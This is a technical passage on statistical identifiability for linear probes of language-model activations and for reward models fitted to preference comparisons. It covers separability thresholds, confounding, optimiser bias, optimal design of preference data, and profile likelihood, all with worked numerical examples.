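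A unique finite fit requires the examples to overlap, meaning that every nonzero choice of weights and offset puts at least one example strictly on the wrong side. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, trace this result for logistic regression to Albert and Anderson. Ford's condition on wins in the Bradley–Terry model is the same requirement applied to comparisons.

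Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how many examples this takes when the activations are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model. In large problems, whether a finite fit exists depends almost entirely on the ratio of dimensions to examples. Below a threshold it almost certainly exists, and above the threshold it almost certainly does not. Their formula gives these values:

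| Labels | Largest ratio of dimensions to examples | Examples for 2,048 dimensions | Examples for 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, unrelated to the activations | 0.5 | 4,100 | 8,200 |
| 90% positive, unrelated to the activations | 0.255 | 8,000 | 16,100 |
| Balanced, and the best linear probe is right 87% of the time | about 0.22 | 9,300 | 18,500 |
| Perfectly predictable from the activations | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

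The top row, two examples per dimension, matches a result that Cover proved in the 1960s. A stronger signal makes the classes easier to separate, so a finite fit requires more examples per dimension. The shift from a finite fit to none is also abrupt in samples of realistic size. In simulations with 4,000 examples, 90% of them positive, a finite fit existed in every run where the ratio of dimensions to examples was below 0.24 and in no run where it was above 0.28.

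Passing the threshold guarantees only that the estimate is finite. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, note that maximum likelihood remains biased when the number of dimensions is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples.

Real activations are not Gaussian, but some differences, such as correlated coordinates and very unequal variances, don't change the threshold. It is the same for any non-singular covariance because an invertible linear map turns one separating hyperplane into another. If the activations stay within a smaller subspace, the threshold depends on the dimension of that subspace instead.

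Extreme values are a bigger problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40. Tang and Ye extend the threshold to elliptical distributions, which have the same ellipsoidal contours as a Gaussian but can have heavier tails. They warn that the formula may fail for some distributions, such as the log-normal. Activations with a few extreme coordinates need not be elliptical. The theory also assumes independent examples, but probe data sets, including Reblitz-Richardson's, often contain matched pairs. The figure of 8,200 is therefore only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, and an analyst can't rely on it as a sample size.

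When the activations predict a property perfectly, collecting more examples never produces a finite fit. More examples can still narrow down the direction, because each new one can rule out some of the hyperplanes that separated the earlier ones.

### Properties that always occur together

Suppose every true statement in a training set has a confident tone and every false one has a hesitant tone. The truth labels then also label tone, so more examples of the same kind cannot show which of the two the probe detects.

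This problem can remain even when the data determine the weights perfectly. Imagine a network with two activation coordinates. The first averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the second averages +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one, and both have independent normal noise with variance one. With unlimited training data in which truth and confidence coincide, logistic regression returns weights of exactly (2, 2). Compare that probe with two others on statements where truth and tone come apart:

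| Weights on the two coordinates | Accuracy on truth when tone matches truth | Accuracy on truth when tone is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the fitted probe | 92% | 50% |
| (2, 0), truth only | 84% | 84% |
| (0, 2), tone only | 84% | 16% |

The fitted probe is the best possible classifier for the training distribution. Its weight vector is identifiable, but the network's truth direction is not, because truth labels only let us measure the combined effect of truth and tone on the activations. Infinitely many ways of dividing that effect between the two would produce the same data.

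If truth and tone coincided in 95% of the texts instead of all of them, the problem would remain, but collecting more texts would reduce it. About 50 in every 1,000 texts would separate the two properties.

Analysts can break correlations between a concept and other properties only for the properties they think of. Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. The probe directions for the six moral categories had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, against 0.013 for a comparison set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence of a shared moral component, but concedes that the component might reflect emotional salience instead. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, likewise warn that probes trained on correlated labels may capture style instead of the concept. *From Isolation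 to Entanglement* (2025) trained one set of its probes only on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated with each other.

The design of the network doesn't settle the matter either. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any feature a transformer reads through a linear map must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. If they are right, we have good reason to expect a truth direction in a network that reads truth this way. But by the same argument we should expect a tone direction too, and we still couldn't tell from the labels which one the probe had found.

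Researchers once hoped to avoid labels altogether. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, and the second rewards confident answers. The idea was that few features of a network other than its knowledge would meet both requirements.

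Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet them. For any feature $g$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$ makes both terms zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts asking the model Chinchilla whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. When they added a character's opinion of the film instead, the probes predicted the opinion.

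Labels for the reviews would have ruled out both distractions, because the added words and opinions were random. Labels can rule out only features that vary independently of them.

### Why software still returns one answer

As in the earlier linear example, a penalty on the squared length of the weights makes the fit unique without adding any evidence. It sets the null-space component of $w$ to zero, because that component lengthens the vector without changing any training score. The choice also depends on the units of measurement, so the same penalty generally selects a different probe if the analyst multiplies one coordinate by ten before fitting.

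Other penalties give different estimates. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz study the Jeffreys-prior penalty, which is based on the Fisher information matrix and gives finite estimates even for separable data. But it needs activations that span all the dimensions, so it would not help with 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. Even where it applies, it tends to shrink the weights too much if the unpenalised estimates are infinite.

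Gradient descent selects a solution even without an explicit penalty. Each step adds a combination of the training activations to the weights, so if the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of those activations. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note that, for an underdetermined least-squares problem, such a run converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data (*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2017). A run that starts from random weights keeps their null-space component, because no step changes it.

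Soudry and colleagues proved that when logistic regression is trained on separable data, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the separating hyperplane farthest from its nearest example. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the nearest ones determine the final direction. Penalising the length of the weight vector and shrinking that penalty towards zero leads to the same separator.

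A probe's direction may keep changing after its loss has visibly stopped improving, because it converges extremely slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

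Different optimisers can converge to different separators. Many analysts train probes with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to a separator that maximises the margin relative to the largest weight rather than to the length of the weight vector. For a positive example at (3, 1) and a negative one at (−3, −1), with no offset, gradient descent tends towards the direction (3, 1) and Adam towards (1, 1). The two directions are 27 degrees apart, and both classify the training examples correctly. But a new activation at (−1, 2) scores −1 with weights (3, 1) and +1 with weights (1, 1).

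This description also leaves out a small constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that when this constant is small and the step size shrinks over time, Adam first approaches the separator from the 2024 result and only much later moves towards the one that gradient descent finds. The delay grows as a power of one over the constant, or exponentially if the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Batch size matters too. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam converges to the gradient-descent separator when it processes one example at a time. Reblitz-Richardson trained each moral probe with Adam for 50 epochs, so another optimiser or stopping time would probably have given a somewhat different direction from the same 64 examples.

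These preferences can be useful for prediction. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that only some separators generalise well, and that standard theory gives better guarantees for those with large margins. But the preferences are weak evidence of which direction the network uses, because nothing in its training favoured arranging its activations so that the maximum-margin separator of 64 sentences would match its computation.

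### Weights, class means and activation patterns

Interpretability researchers use the word "direction" for at least three quantities. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of texts with and without the property, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of activations within each class. The class-mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best linear classifier has weights

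$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

and logistic regression converges to the same direction as data accumulate. The activation pattern of a probe is $\Sigma_h w$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations together. It describes how each coordinate varies with the probe's score.

A probe's weights can be large on a coordinate unrelated to the property. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second, and the noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best weights are then proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. An analyst who read the weights as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the property lowers the second coordinate. The activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0), the same direction as the class-mean difference. Sadeghi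 and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that these two directions always match for the best linear classifier.

The three quantities need different amounts of data:

| Quantity | What it describes | With fewer examples than dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | How to combine coordinates to predict the label | Not determined without a penalty or some other rule |
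| Class-mean difference | How the average activation differs between the classes | Unique estimate, but possibly very noisy |
| Activation pattern | How activations vary with the probe's score | The same for all weights that give the same training scores |

Estimating the weights requires inverting $\Sigma_W$, but an estimate of $\Sigma_W$ from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore replace it with $\Sigma_W + \lambda I$, and the resulting direction depends on $\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ gives the class-mean difference. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result is the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies outside the variation seen within the classes, rather than the ideal classifier.

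Computing the class-mean difference doesn't require inverting a matrix, so any sample with both classes gives a unique estimate. The estimate improves with more data, but it can still be poor. With 32 independent examples per class, each coordinate of the estimate has a standard error of a quarter of the within-class standard deviation. If the true difference is also that large on each of 2,048 independent coordinates, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.7.

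The activation pattern avoids the null-space problem because it depends on the weights only through the scores. Separability is still a problem, since different separators generally give different scores and therefore different patterns. Confounding affects the class-mean difference, the weights and the activation pattern. In the example of truth and tone, all three point along (1, 1).

The best direction depends on the use. Across three language models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a covariance-adjusted probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, while the class-mean difference did so 60 to 89% of the time. Directions closer to the class-mean difference worked better for steering the models.

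The class-mean difference and the probe's weight vector also change differently when the units change. Multiplying one activation coordinate by ten makes the class-mean difference on that coordinate ten times as large, while the weight that gives the same score becomes one tenth as large. The angle between the two vectors therefore depends partly on the units, and a large angle does not show that either estimate is wrong.

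*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models represent a hierarchy of instructions, compared three directions in Llama-3.1-8B: the class-mean difference, a covariance-adjusted direction and a logistic probe. All three separated the classes cleanly. The class-mean difference had an average absolute cosine of 0.022 with the covariance-adjusted direction and 0.069 with the logistic probe. These values are low partly because the class-mean difference estimates a different quantity from the other two. The covariance-adjusted and logistic directions would coincide for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data, so their average cosine of only 0.296 is stronger evidence that the data, the fitting methods or the Gaussian assumption left the weights poorly determined.

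## Testing identifiability before collecting data

An analyst can find many of these ambiguities before collecting any labels. The responses the developer plans to compare alone determine whether the feature differences span the feature space, and the activations alone determine a probe's null space. The precision of the estimates depends on the labels only through their probabilities, which the analyst can guess or vary. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since a plan that fails one needs changing before anyone spends time on the rest.

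### The procedure

The analyst starts by writing down the model, the planned data and the quantity of interest. Suppose a developer wants to know how much labellers value helpfulness and length. The reward is $w_1$ times helpfulness plus $w_2$ times length, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs will come from a language model whose more helpful answers tend to be longer. In half of the planned pairs, the first response is 1.1 units more helpful and 0.9 units longer than the second. In the other half, it is 0.9 units more helpful and 1.1 units longer. The later calculations are based on these assumptions, so if labellers also care about formatting and the developer leaves it out, no calculation with the two features alone will reveal the mistake.

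The analyst next computes the rank of the matrix of planned feature differences, which has one row per pair. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and computing it requires the responses, or a sample like them, but no labels. If the rank is lower than the number of weights, the weights are not identifiable. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives an example with three features. Two of them describe only the prompt, so they cancel in the differences and the rank is one. Some earlier papers assumed that the weights sum to zero so that they would be unique, but in this example that assumption removes only one of the two free directions.

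The helpfulness plan passes, because (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) are linearly independent. But they are nearly the same, and the rank gives no warning of that. The analyst therefore needs the expected Fisher information, which also requires a guess at the weights. If choices are near even, each comparison contributes 0.25 times the outer product of its feature difference with itself, and the average over the two kinds of pair is

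$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue is 0.5 along the sum of the weights, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and 0.005 along their difference, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. After $n$ comparisons, the standard error along the difference is $1/\sqrt{0.005\,n}$, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 20,000 comparisons, compared with 200 along the sum.

Suppose the developer instead uses equal numbers of pairs with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1). The information is then 0.25 in both directions, and 400 comparisons give a standard error of 0.1 in each. Someone has to find or write pairs in which the more helpful answer is the shorter one, but the new plan needs 98% fewer labels.

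Because the information depends on the true weights, the analyst should repeat the calculation over the range that seems plausible. These are the numbers of comparisons that give a standard error of at most 0.1 in every direction:

| True weights on helpfulness and length | Original plan | Plan with (1, 1) and (1, −1) pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20,000 | 400 |
| (1, 0) | 25,500 | 510 |
| (1, 1) | 47,600 | 950 |
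| (2, 2) | 283,000 | 5,700 |

Large weights make the choices predictable. With weights of (2, 2), the better response in a pair with a difference of (1, 1) is chosen 98% of the time, so most labels add little information. Pairs with a difference of (0.5, 0.5) would be more informative, even though the responses differ less.

A small pilot in which labellers judge the same pairs twice can replace some of this guesswork. If the two judgments are independent, they agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is half the rate of disagreement. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75–85% of the time. Preference labels with that consistency would have an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.075 to 0.125 rather than 0.25, so the two plans would need roughly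 two to three times as many comparisons as the first row suggests. The pilot will overstate consistency if labellers remember their first answers.

### Recovering known parameters

Simulation tests identifiability more directly than the Fisher information, which is a local, large-sample approximation. Preston and colleagues recommend generating synthetic data from known parameters, with realistic noise and sampling, then trying to infer those parameters from the data alone. For a single fit, they consider testing near the expected true value enough. A pipeline that will fit many future data sets needs tests at values across the whole plausible range.

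In the example, the developer could set the weights to (1, 0), simulate 400 labels under each plan, refit, and repeat this a few hundred times. The Fisher information predicts that 95% of the estimated helpfulness weights will fall between about −0.1 and 2.1 under the original plan, and between about 0.8 and 1.2 under the revised plan. If the simulated estimates are much more spread out than this, the approximation is poor at this sample size.

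Comparing likelihoods helps to distinguish two possible causes of a failed recovery. If the refitted parameters have a lower likelihood than the true ones, the optimiser failed to find the maximum. If they have an equal or higher likelihood but are far from the true values, the data are insufficient.

A regulariser can make a simulation recover the true weights even when the data don't identify them. In the earlier case where helpfulness and length always differ by the same amount, an analyst who simulated from (0.5, 0.5) would recover those weights nearly every time, because a light penalty favours them. Simulating from (1, 0) or (3, −2) would expose the problem, so it is important to include true weights that the regulariser disfavours.

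For a neural reward model, the analyst can treat an existing reward model as the truth, use it to label the planned pairs, and train new models on those labels with several random seeds. The analyst should then compare the new models' rankings of the responses that matter, since comparing their weights is pointless. These simulations take little compute if the language model stays frozen. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) retrained a small network on stored embeddings with 10,000 labels in a few minutes. If the developer plans to train the whole language model, each simulation requires a full training run. The results may be too optimistic, since a network can probably recover another network's scores more easily than human preferences.

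### Simulating a rival explanation

All of these simulations generate labels from the explanation the analyst expects to be true. The analyst should also generate labels from a rival explanation. In the example, the developer may hope to conclude that labellers care only about helpfulness, with weights of (1, 0), when they actually care only about length, with weights of (0, 1).

Under the original plan, the two explanations make almost the same predictions. The helpfulness explanation predicts that the first response wins 75% of (1.1, 0.9) pairs and 71% of (0.9, 1.1) pairs, and the length explanation predicts the reverse. It takes about 760 comparisons for the expected log-likelihood ratio to favour the true explanation by 20 to 1. Under the revised plan, about 13 are enough, because the two explanations make opposite predictions for (1, −1) pairs. Both figures are far below the number needed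 for a standard error of 0.1, so a developer who only has to choose between these two explanations can do so even with a poor plan.

Rival explanations that the model leaves out are often more worrying. The developer could score the planned responses for formatting, generate labels from those scores alone, and fit the model with helpfulness and length. If the fit is good and helpfulness gets a large positive weight, the same result in the real study would be weak evidence that labellers value helpfulness. The developer can address this by measuring formatting and varying it separately. This simulation needs a score for each rival explanation and doesn't protect against those nobody thought of.

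### Criteria for a good design

The developer improved the plan above by noticing the weak direction. With thousands of features, the choice of pairs needs an automatic rule. Statisticians have developed such rules under the name of optimal design, and each one reduces the information matrix to a single number:

- D-optimal designs maximise the determinant of the matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.
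- A-optimal designs minimise the trace of its inverse, which is the sum of the variances of the estimates.
- E-optimal designs maximise its smallest eigenvalue, which minimises the variance in the worst direction.

The criteria can recommend different plans. Suppose the developer can find pairs with a difference of (1, 1), but the pairs that break the correlation differ by only (0.5, −0.5). If choices are near even, a (1, 1) pair gives information of 0.5 along the sum, and a (0.5, −0.5) pair gives 0.125 along the difference. For a budget of 1,000 comparisons, the best plans are:

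| Criterion | Share of (0.5, −0.5) pairs | Standard error along the sum | Standard error along the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| A | 67% | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| E | 80% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

E-optimality is the natural choice if the concern is a nearly undetermined direction. D-optimality is easier to compute, and it selects the same data whatever the units of the features, which are arbitrary for the hidden layers of a network. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because A-optimality requires inverting the information matrix, and another criterion, G-optimality, requires specifying which inputs need precise predictions. Liu and colleagues choose D-optimality because it spreads information over all the directions, but they also suggest monitoring the smallest eigenvalue to see whether the initial sample needs enlarging.

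### Optimal design for preference data

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used these ideas to choose all the comparisons before anyone labels them. Their method starts from a large pool of prompts and responses and assumes that the reward is linear in known features. It distributes the labels over the pool to minimise the largest uncertainty about the reward difference in any candidate pair. They measure the reward lost when a developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward, on the prompt where this loss is largest. With $d$ features and $T$ labels, the loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

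However, the guarantee requires at least $d^2$ labels. A representation with 4,096 coordinates would need about 17 million, but Scheid and colleagues say preference data sets usually contain 1,000 to 100,000. A data set of 100,000 labels would meet the requirement only for representations with up to about 316 coordinates.

Liu and colleagues object that this design leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, and so treats a lopsided comparison as though it were as informative as an even one. Their method includes the factor. After each label or batch of labels, the method re-estimates the weights, calculates how much each remaining comparison would increase the determinant, and picks the one that would increase it most.

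The method also chooses who should label each pair. It assumes that an annotator with consistency $\beta$ prefers the better response with probability $p$, whose log-odds are $\beta$ times the reward difference. The information from a label is then proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, so the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. If the reward difference is 1, this expression equals 0.42 for an annotator with $\beta = 2$ but only 0.17 for one with $\beta = 5$, who almost always gives the expected answer.

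In a simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 3.30 with random selection, 1.48 when the method chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it also chose the annotators. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, random selection would need about five times as many labels to match the error from choosing only the pairs, and about seven times as many to match the error from choosing both.

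The gains on real preferences were much smaller. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 labels from a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, with 3,072 features from the language model Gemma-7b-it. They then let each reward model pick the best of two to four responses and averaged the human ratings of its picks:

| Selection method | Average rating, batches of 50 | Average rating, batches of 100 |
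|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators chosen by the method | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators chosen, pairs random | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs chosen, annotators random | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The full method performed best, but using only its pair selection did worse than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that 5,000 labels is only 1.6 per feature, and an unpenalised logistic regression typically needs more than that to give finite estimates. The theory behind the method describes what happens as the number of labels grows without limit.

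Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules, testing eight on two data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they used a rule to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, labelled those pairs with an existing reward model, and trained a small reward network on all the labels so far. They computed the information matrix from the features in that network's last layer.

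Some of the rules select pairs that the current model considers close to even, and others select pairs with diverse features. The two D-optimal rules favor both properties because they maximize the determinant of the information matrix, and one of them also takes earlier labels into account. These two rules gave the most accurate rankings and the most stable training. They did even better with smaller batches, because the reward network could be used sooner to choose the next pairs. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't report how many labels the rules saved.

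They also found that learning was faster under every rule when responses to different prompts could be compared. Comparing responses to the same prompt leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and comparisons across prompts add information about these constants. A reward model can make such comparisons easily, but a person may struggle to say whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question.

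In 2026, attention turned from the precision of the reward to the quality of the trained language model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They propose generating many responses per prompt, which is cheap, and paying for labels only on the most useful pairs. Their design minimises

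$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the chosen pairs vary in each direction of parameter space, $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse, and $I$ measures how much an error in each direction changes the model's output probabilities. This is A-optimality with each direction weighted by its importance, so the design spends few labels on directions that hardly matter. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall in the training objective that are both proportional to this trace divided by the number of labels.

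Two experiments tested the design on language models. In the first, GPT-2-large was trained on film reviews using 175 comparisons that the design selected from pools of candidates. It produced more positive text than a model trained on arbitrary comparisons when both had diverged equally from the original model. In the second, Pythia-2.8B was trained on about 80,000 or 96,000 pairs selected from a pool of 160,800. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the resulting answers more often at every sampling temperature tested. However, arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and these models are small and old.

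### What an optimal design takes for granted

The best design depends on the parameters that the developer wants to learn, so it can't be calculated exactly in advance. Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues update the design as labels arrive. Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for feedback before choosing each pair, and suggest batches as a compromise. Han and colleagues calculate the design from the parameters of the original language model, because they expect training to keep the new model close to it. In their synthetic tests, this did almost as well as using the true parameters, but the theoretical guarantee weakens as the two models become less similar.

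The remaining option is to average over the unknown parameters. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) does this when learning a user's taste in images, by replacing the probability of choosing each of $K$ options with $1/K$. For pairs, this sets every $p$ to one half, so the design again does not account for how lopsided each comparison is. The average of $p$ may well be one half, but the average of $p(1-p)$ is below 0.25 whenever $p$ varies, so the substitution overstates the information from pairs whose rewards differ greatly. Even so, the method needed fewer questions than random selection.

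Most of the theory also assumes a fixed feature map. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change, and pairs that looked informative may no longer be. Liu and colleagues' method still beat the alternatives in a simulation where the reward's features depended on the parameters, but that simulation had only five parameters. For larger networks, they suggest replacing the feature difference with the gradient of the reward difference, but they don't prove that this works.

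The most serious assumption is that the model is right. An optimal design concentrates on the comparisons that are most informative if the model holds, and these may be useless for detecting that it doesn't. The revised plan for helpfulness and length has this weakness because it produces only two win rates, one for (1, 1) pairs and one for (1, −1) pairs, and two weights can fit any two win rates perfectly. Adding some (1, 0) pairs would provide a test, because under a linear reward their log-odds should equal the average of the other two. Reserving part of the budget for such checks is sensible, even though it makes the design less efficient if the model holds. Preston and colleagues similarly note that when no parameter value can reproduce the data, identifiability checks overstate how closely the estimates will match the real quantities.

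### Overlap and deliberate variation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the choice of comparisons as a problem of causal inference. To predict what people would prefer if a response were shorter but equally accurate, the data need overlap, meaning that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing. Overlap is a stronger requirement than the span condition because it doesn't assume a linear reward. A developer can determine two linear weights from two kinds of pair, but can't learn from them that people want short summaries and long stories. That requires short and long responses to both kinds of request.

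Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weak overlap on UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and hid both scores from the reward model. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences in the two scores had different correlations:

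| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The usual held-out test barely detects the problem. Some of the gap between the columns does not come from training, since the gap is almost five points even with no correlation. Pairs whose scores point in opposite directions are probably harder because their rewards are closer. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% down the last column is a better measure of the damage. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so training on ordinary preference data already causes much of this drop. For normally distributed differences, the two features disagree in only 28% of pairs at that correlation, and in 14% at 0.9. The researchers note that the problem is one of practical,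 not structural, identifiability.

Overlap can also fail because of who writes the prompts. In another experiment, one group of simulated users judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried scored below 55% on the other type. Accuracy on those prompts improved with more mixing of groups and prompt types in the training data. An architecture designed to ignore prompt type helped when there was some mixing but could not make up for having none. A developer can prevent this problem by assigning prompts to labellers at random.

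Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend varying features deliberately, for example by generating two responses that differ in only one respect. For helpfulness and length, that means pairs with differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would then take 800 comparisons, twice as many as with (1, 1) and (1, −1) pairs, but each win rate would depend on a single weight. It is hard to change only one feature of a text. A model told to shorten an answer may also drop a caveat, and labellers may respond to the missing caveat rather than the length. The developer should measure the other features of the edited responses before sending them to labellers.

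### Adapting the procedure to probes

Recording activations for a probe takes little more compute than running the network, so an analyst can collect them for far more texts than anyone will label. The analyst then chooses which texts to label and which contrasting texts to write. The plan should specify the layer, the regulariser, the texts on which the analyst will use the probe, and other properties that might coincide with the labelled one.

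The rank check compares two sets of unlabelled activations, one from the texts to be labelled and one from the texts on which the probe will be used. The analyst projects each activation in the second set onto the span of the first and calculates how much of its squared length lies outside that span. The larger this remainder, the more the probe's null space could affect its labels on the second set of texts. A small remainder does not show that the probe's direction is correct.

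The Fisher information for a probe has the same form as for comparisons, except that the activation replaces the feature difference and the offset adds a coordinate. It is most useful for properties that people label inconsistently or that activations predict imperfectly. If the activations predict the label almost perfectly, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for nearly every text, and a calculation that assumes near-even labels will greatly overstate the information. A D-optimal rule can still choose a varied set of texts, but it tends to pick extreme activations. Rescaling the coordinates won't prevent this because the rule makes the same choices in any units, so the analyst may need to exclude outliers first.

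Simulation is especially convenient for probes because the analyst can use real activations and simulate only the labels. They choose a direction, generate labels from it, fit the probe to those labels with the planned regulariser and stopping rule, and measure the cosine between the chosen and recovered directions. Because real activations keep the network's correlations and outliers, this test avoids the Gaussian assumption behind the usual thresholds. It should include some directions along which the activations vary little, since these are the hardest to recover.

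An analyst can often tell without fitting a model whether the planned data will separate the intended explanation from a rival. To find a truth direction, for example, they can label the planned texts for tone as well as truth and count how often the two labels disagree. If the labels agree on 95% of 1,000 balanced texts, the separate effect of truth on an activation coordinate is about as uncertain as it would be with 190 texts divided equally among true and confident, true and hesitant, false and confident, and false and hesitant. Writing more texts with the rare combinations is therefore a much better use of money than labelling more ordinary texts.

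Matched pairs can reduce the noise further. If the true and false versions of a statement share most of their wording, their activations share much of the variation due to topic and style. With a correlation of 0.9 between the versions, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated class-mean difference to a tenth. But changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Lyon is the capital of France" makes the sentence less probable as well as false, so a probe might detect probability rather than truth. The analyst can check for this in advance by ranking the planned statements by the probability the language model assigns them. If that ranking separates the true statements from the false ones, the plan needs some improbable truths and some common falsehoods.

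## Testing identifiability after fitting

Calculations done before data collection depend on guesses about the labels. Once the labels exist, an analyst can measure how much worse the fit becomes when a parameter moves away from its best value. If the fit barely changes, the data don't determine the parameter. The profile likelihood measures this change in fit for one quantity at a time. It takes too long to compute for every weight of a large probe, so analysts also need faster checks. Each of these misses some cases.

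### Computing a profile

Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, demonstrate the method on an object cooling from 180 °C. They simulate 11 noisy temperature readings over 100 minutes and treat the room temperature and the cooling rate as unknown. To profile the room temperature:

1. Fit both parameters. The best fit is a room temperature of 25.4 °C and a cooling rate of 0.053 per minute.
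2. Fix the room temperature at another value, such as 10 °C.
3. Refit the cooling rate with the room temperature held there. The best rate is now 0.040, and the log-likelihood is 5.78 below its maximum.
4. Repeat for a grid of room temperatures and plot the best log-likelihood at each.
5. Keep every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. These values form an approximate 95% confidence interval, which excludes 10 °C.

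The number 1.92 is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It applies to one parameter at a time, so if an analyst profiles all 2,048 weights of a probe, about 100 of the intervals will exclude the true values of their weights.

The refitting in step 3 is essential. In the earlier probe with two coordinates correlated at 0.98, the profile interval for the first weight is −0.5 to 1.5. Varying the first weight while holding the second at its fitted value would give 0.3 to 0.7, because the second weight could no longer compensate.

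### Reading the shape

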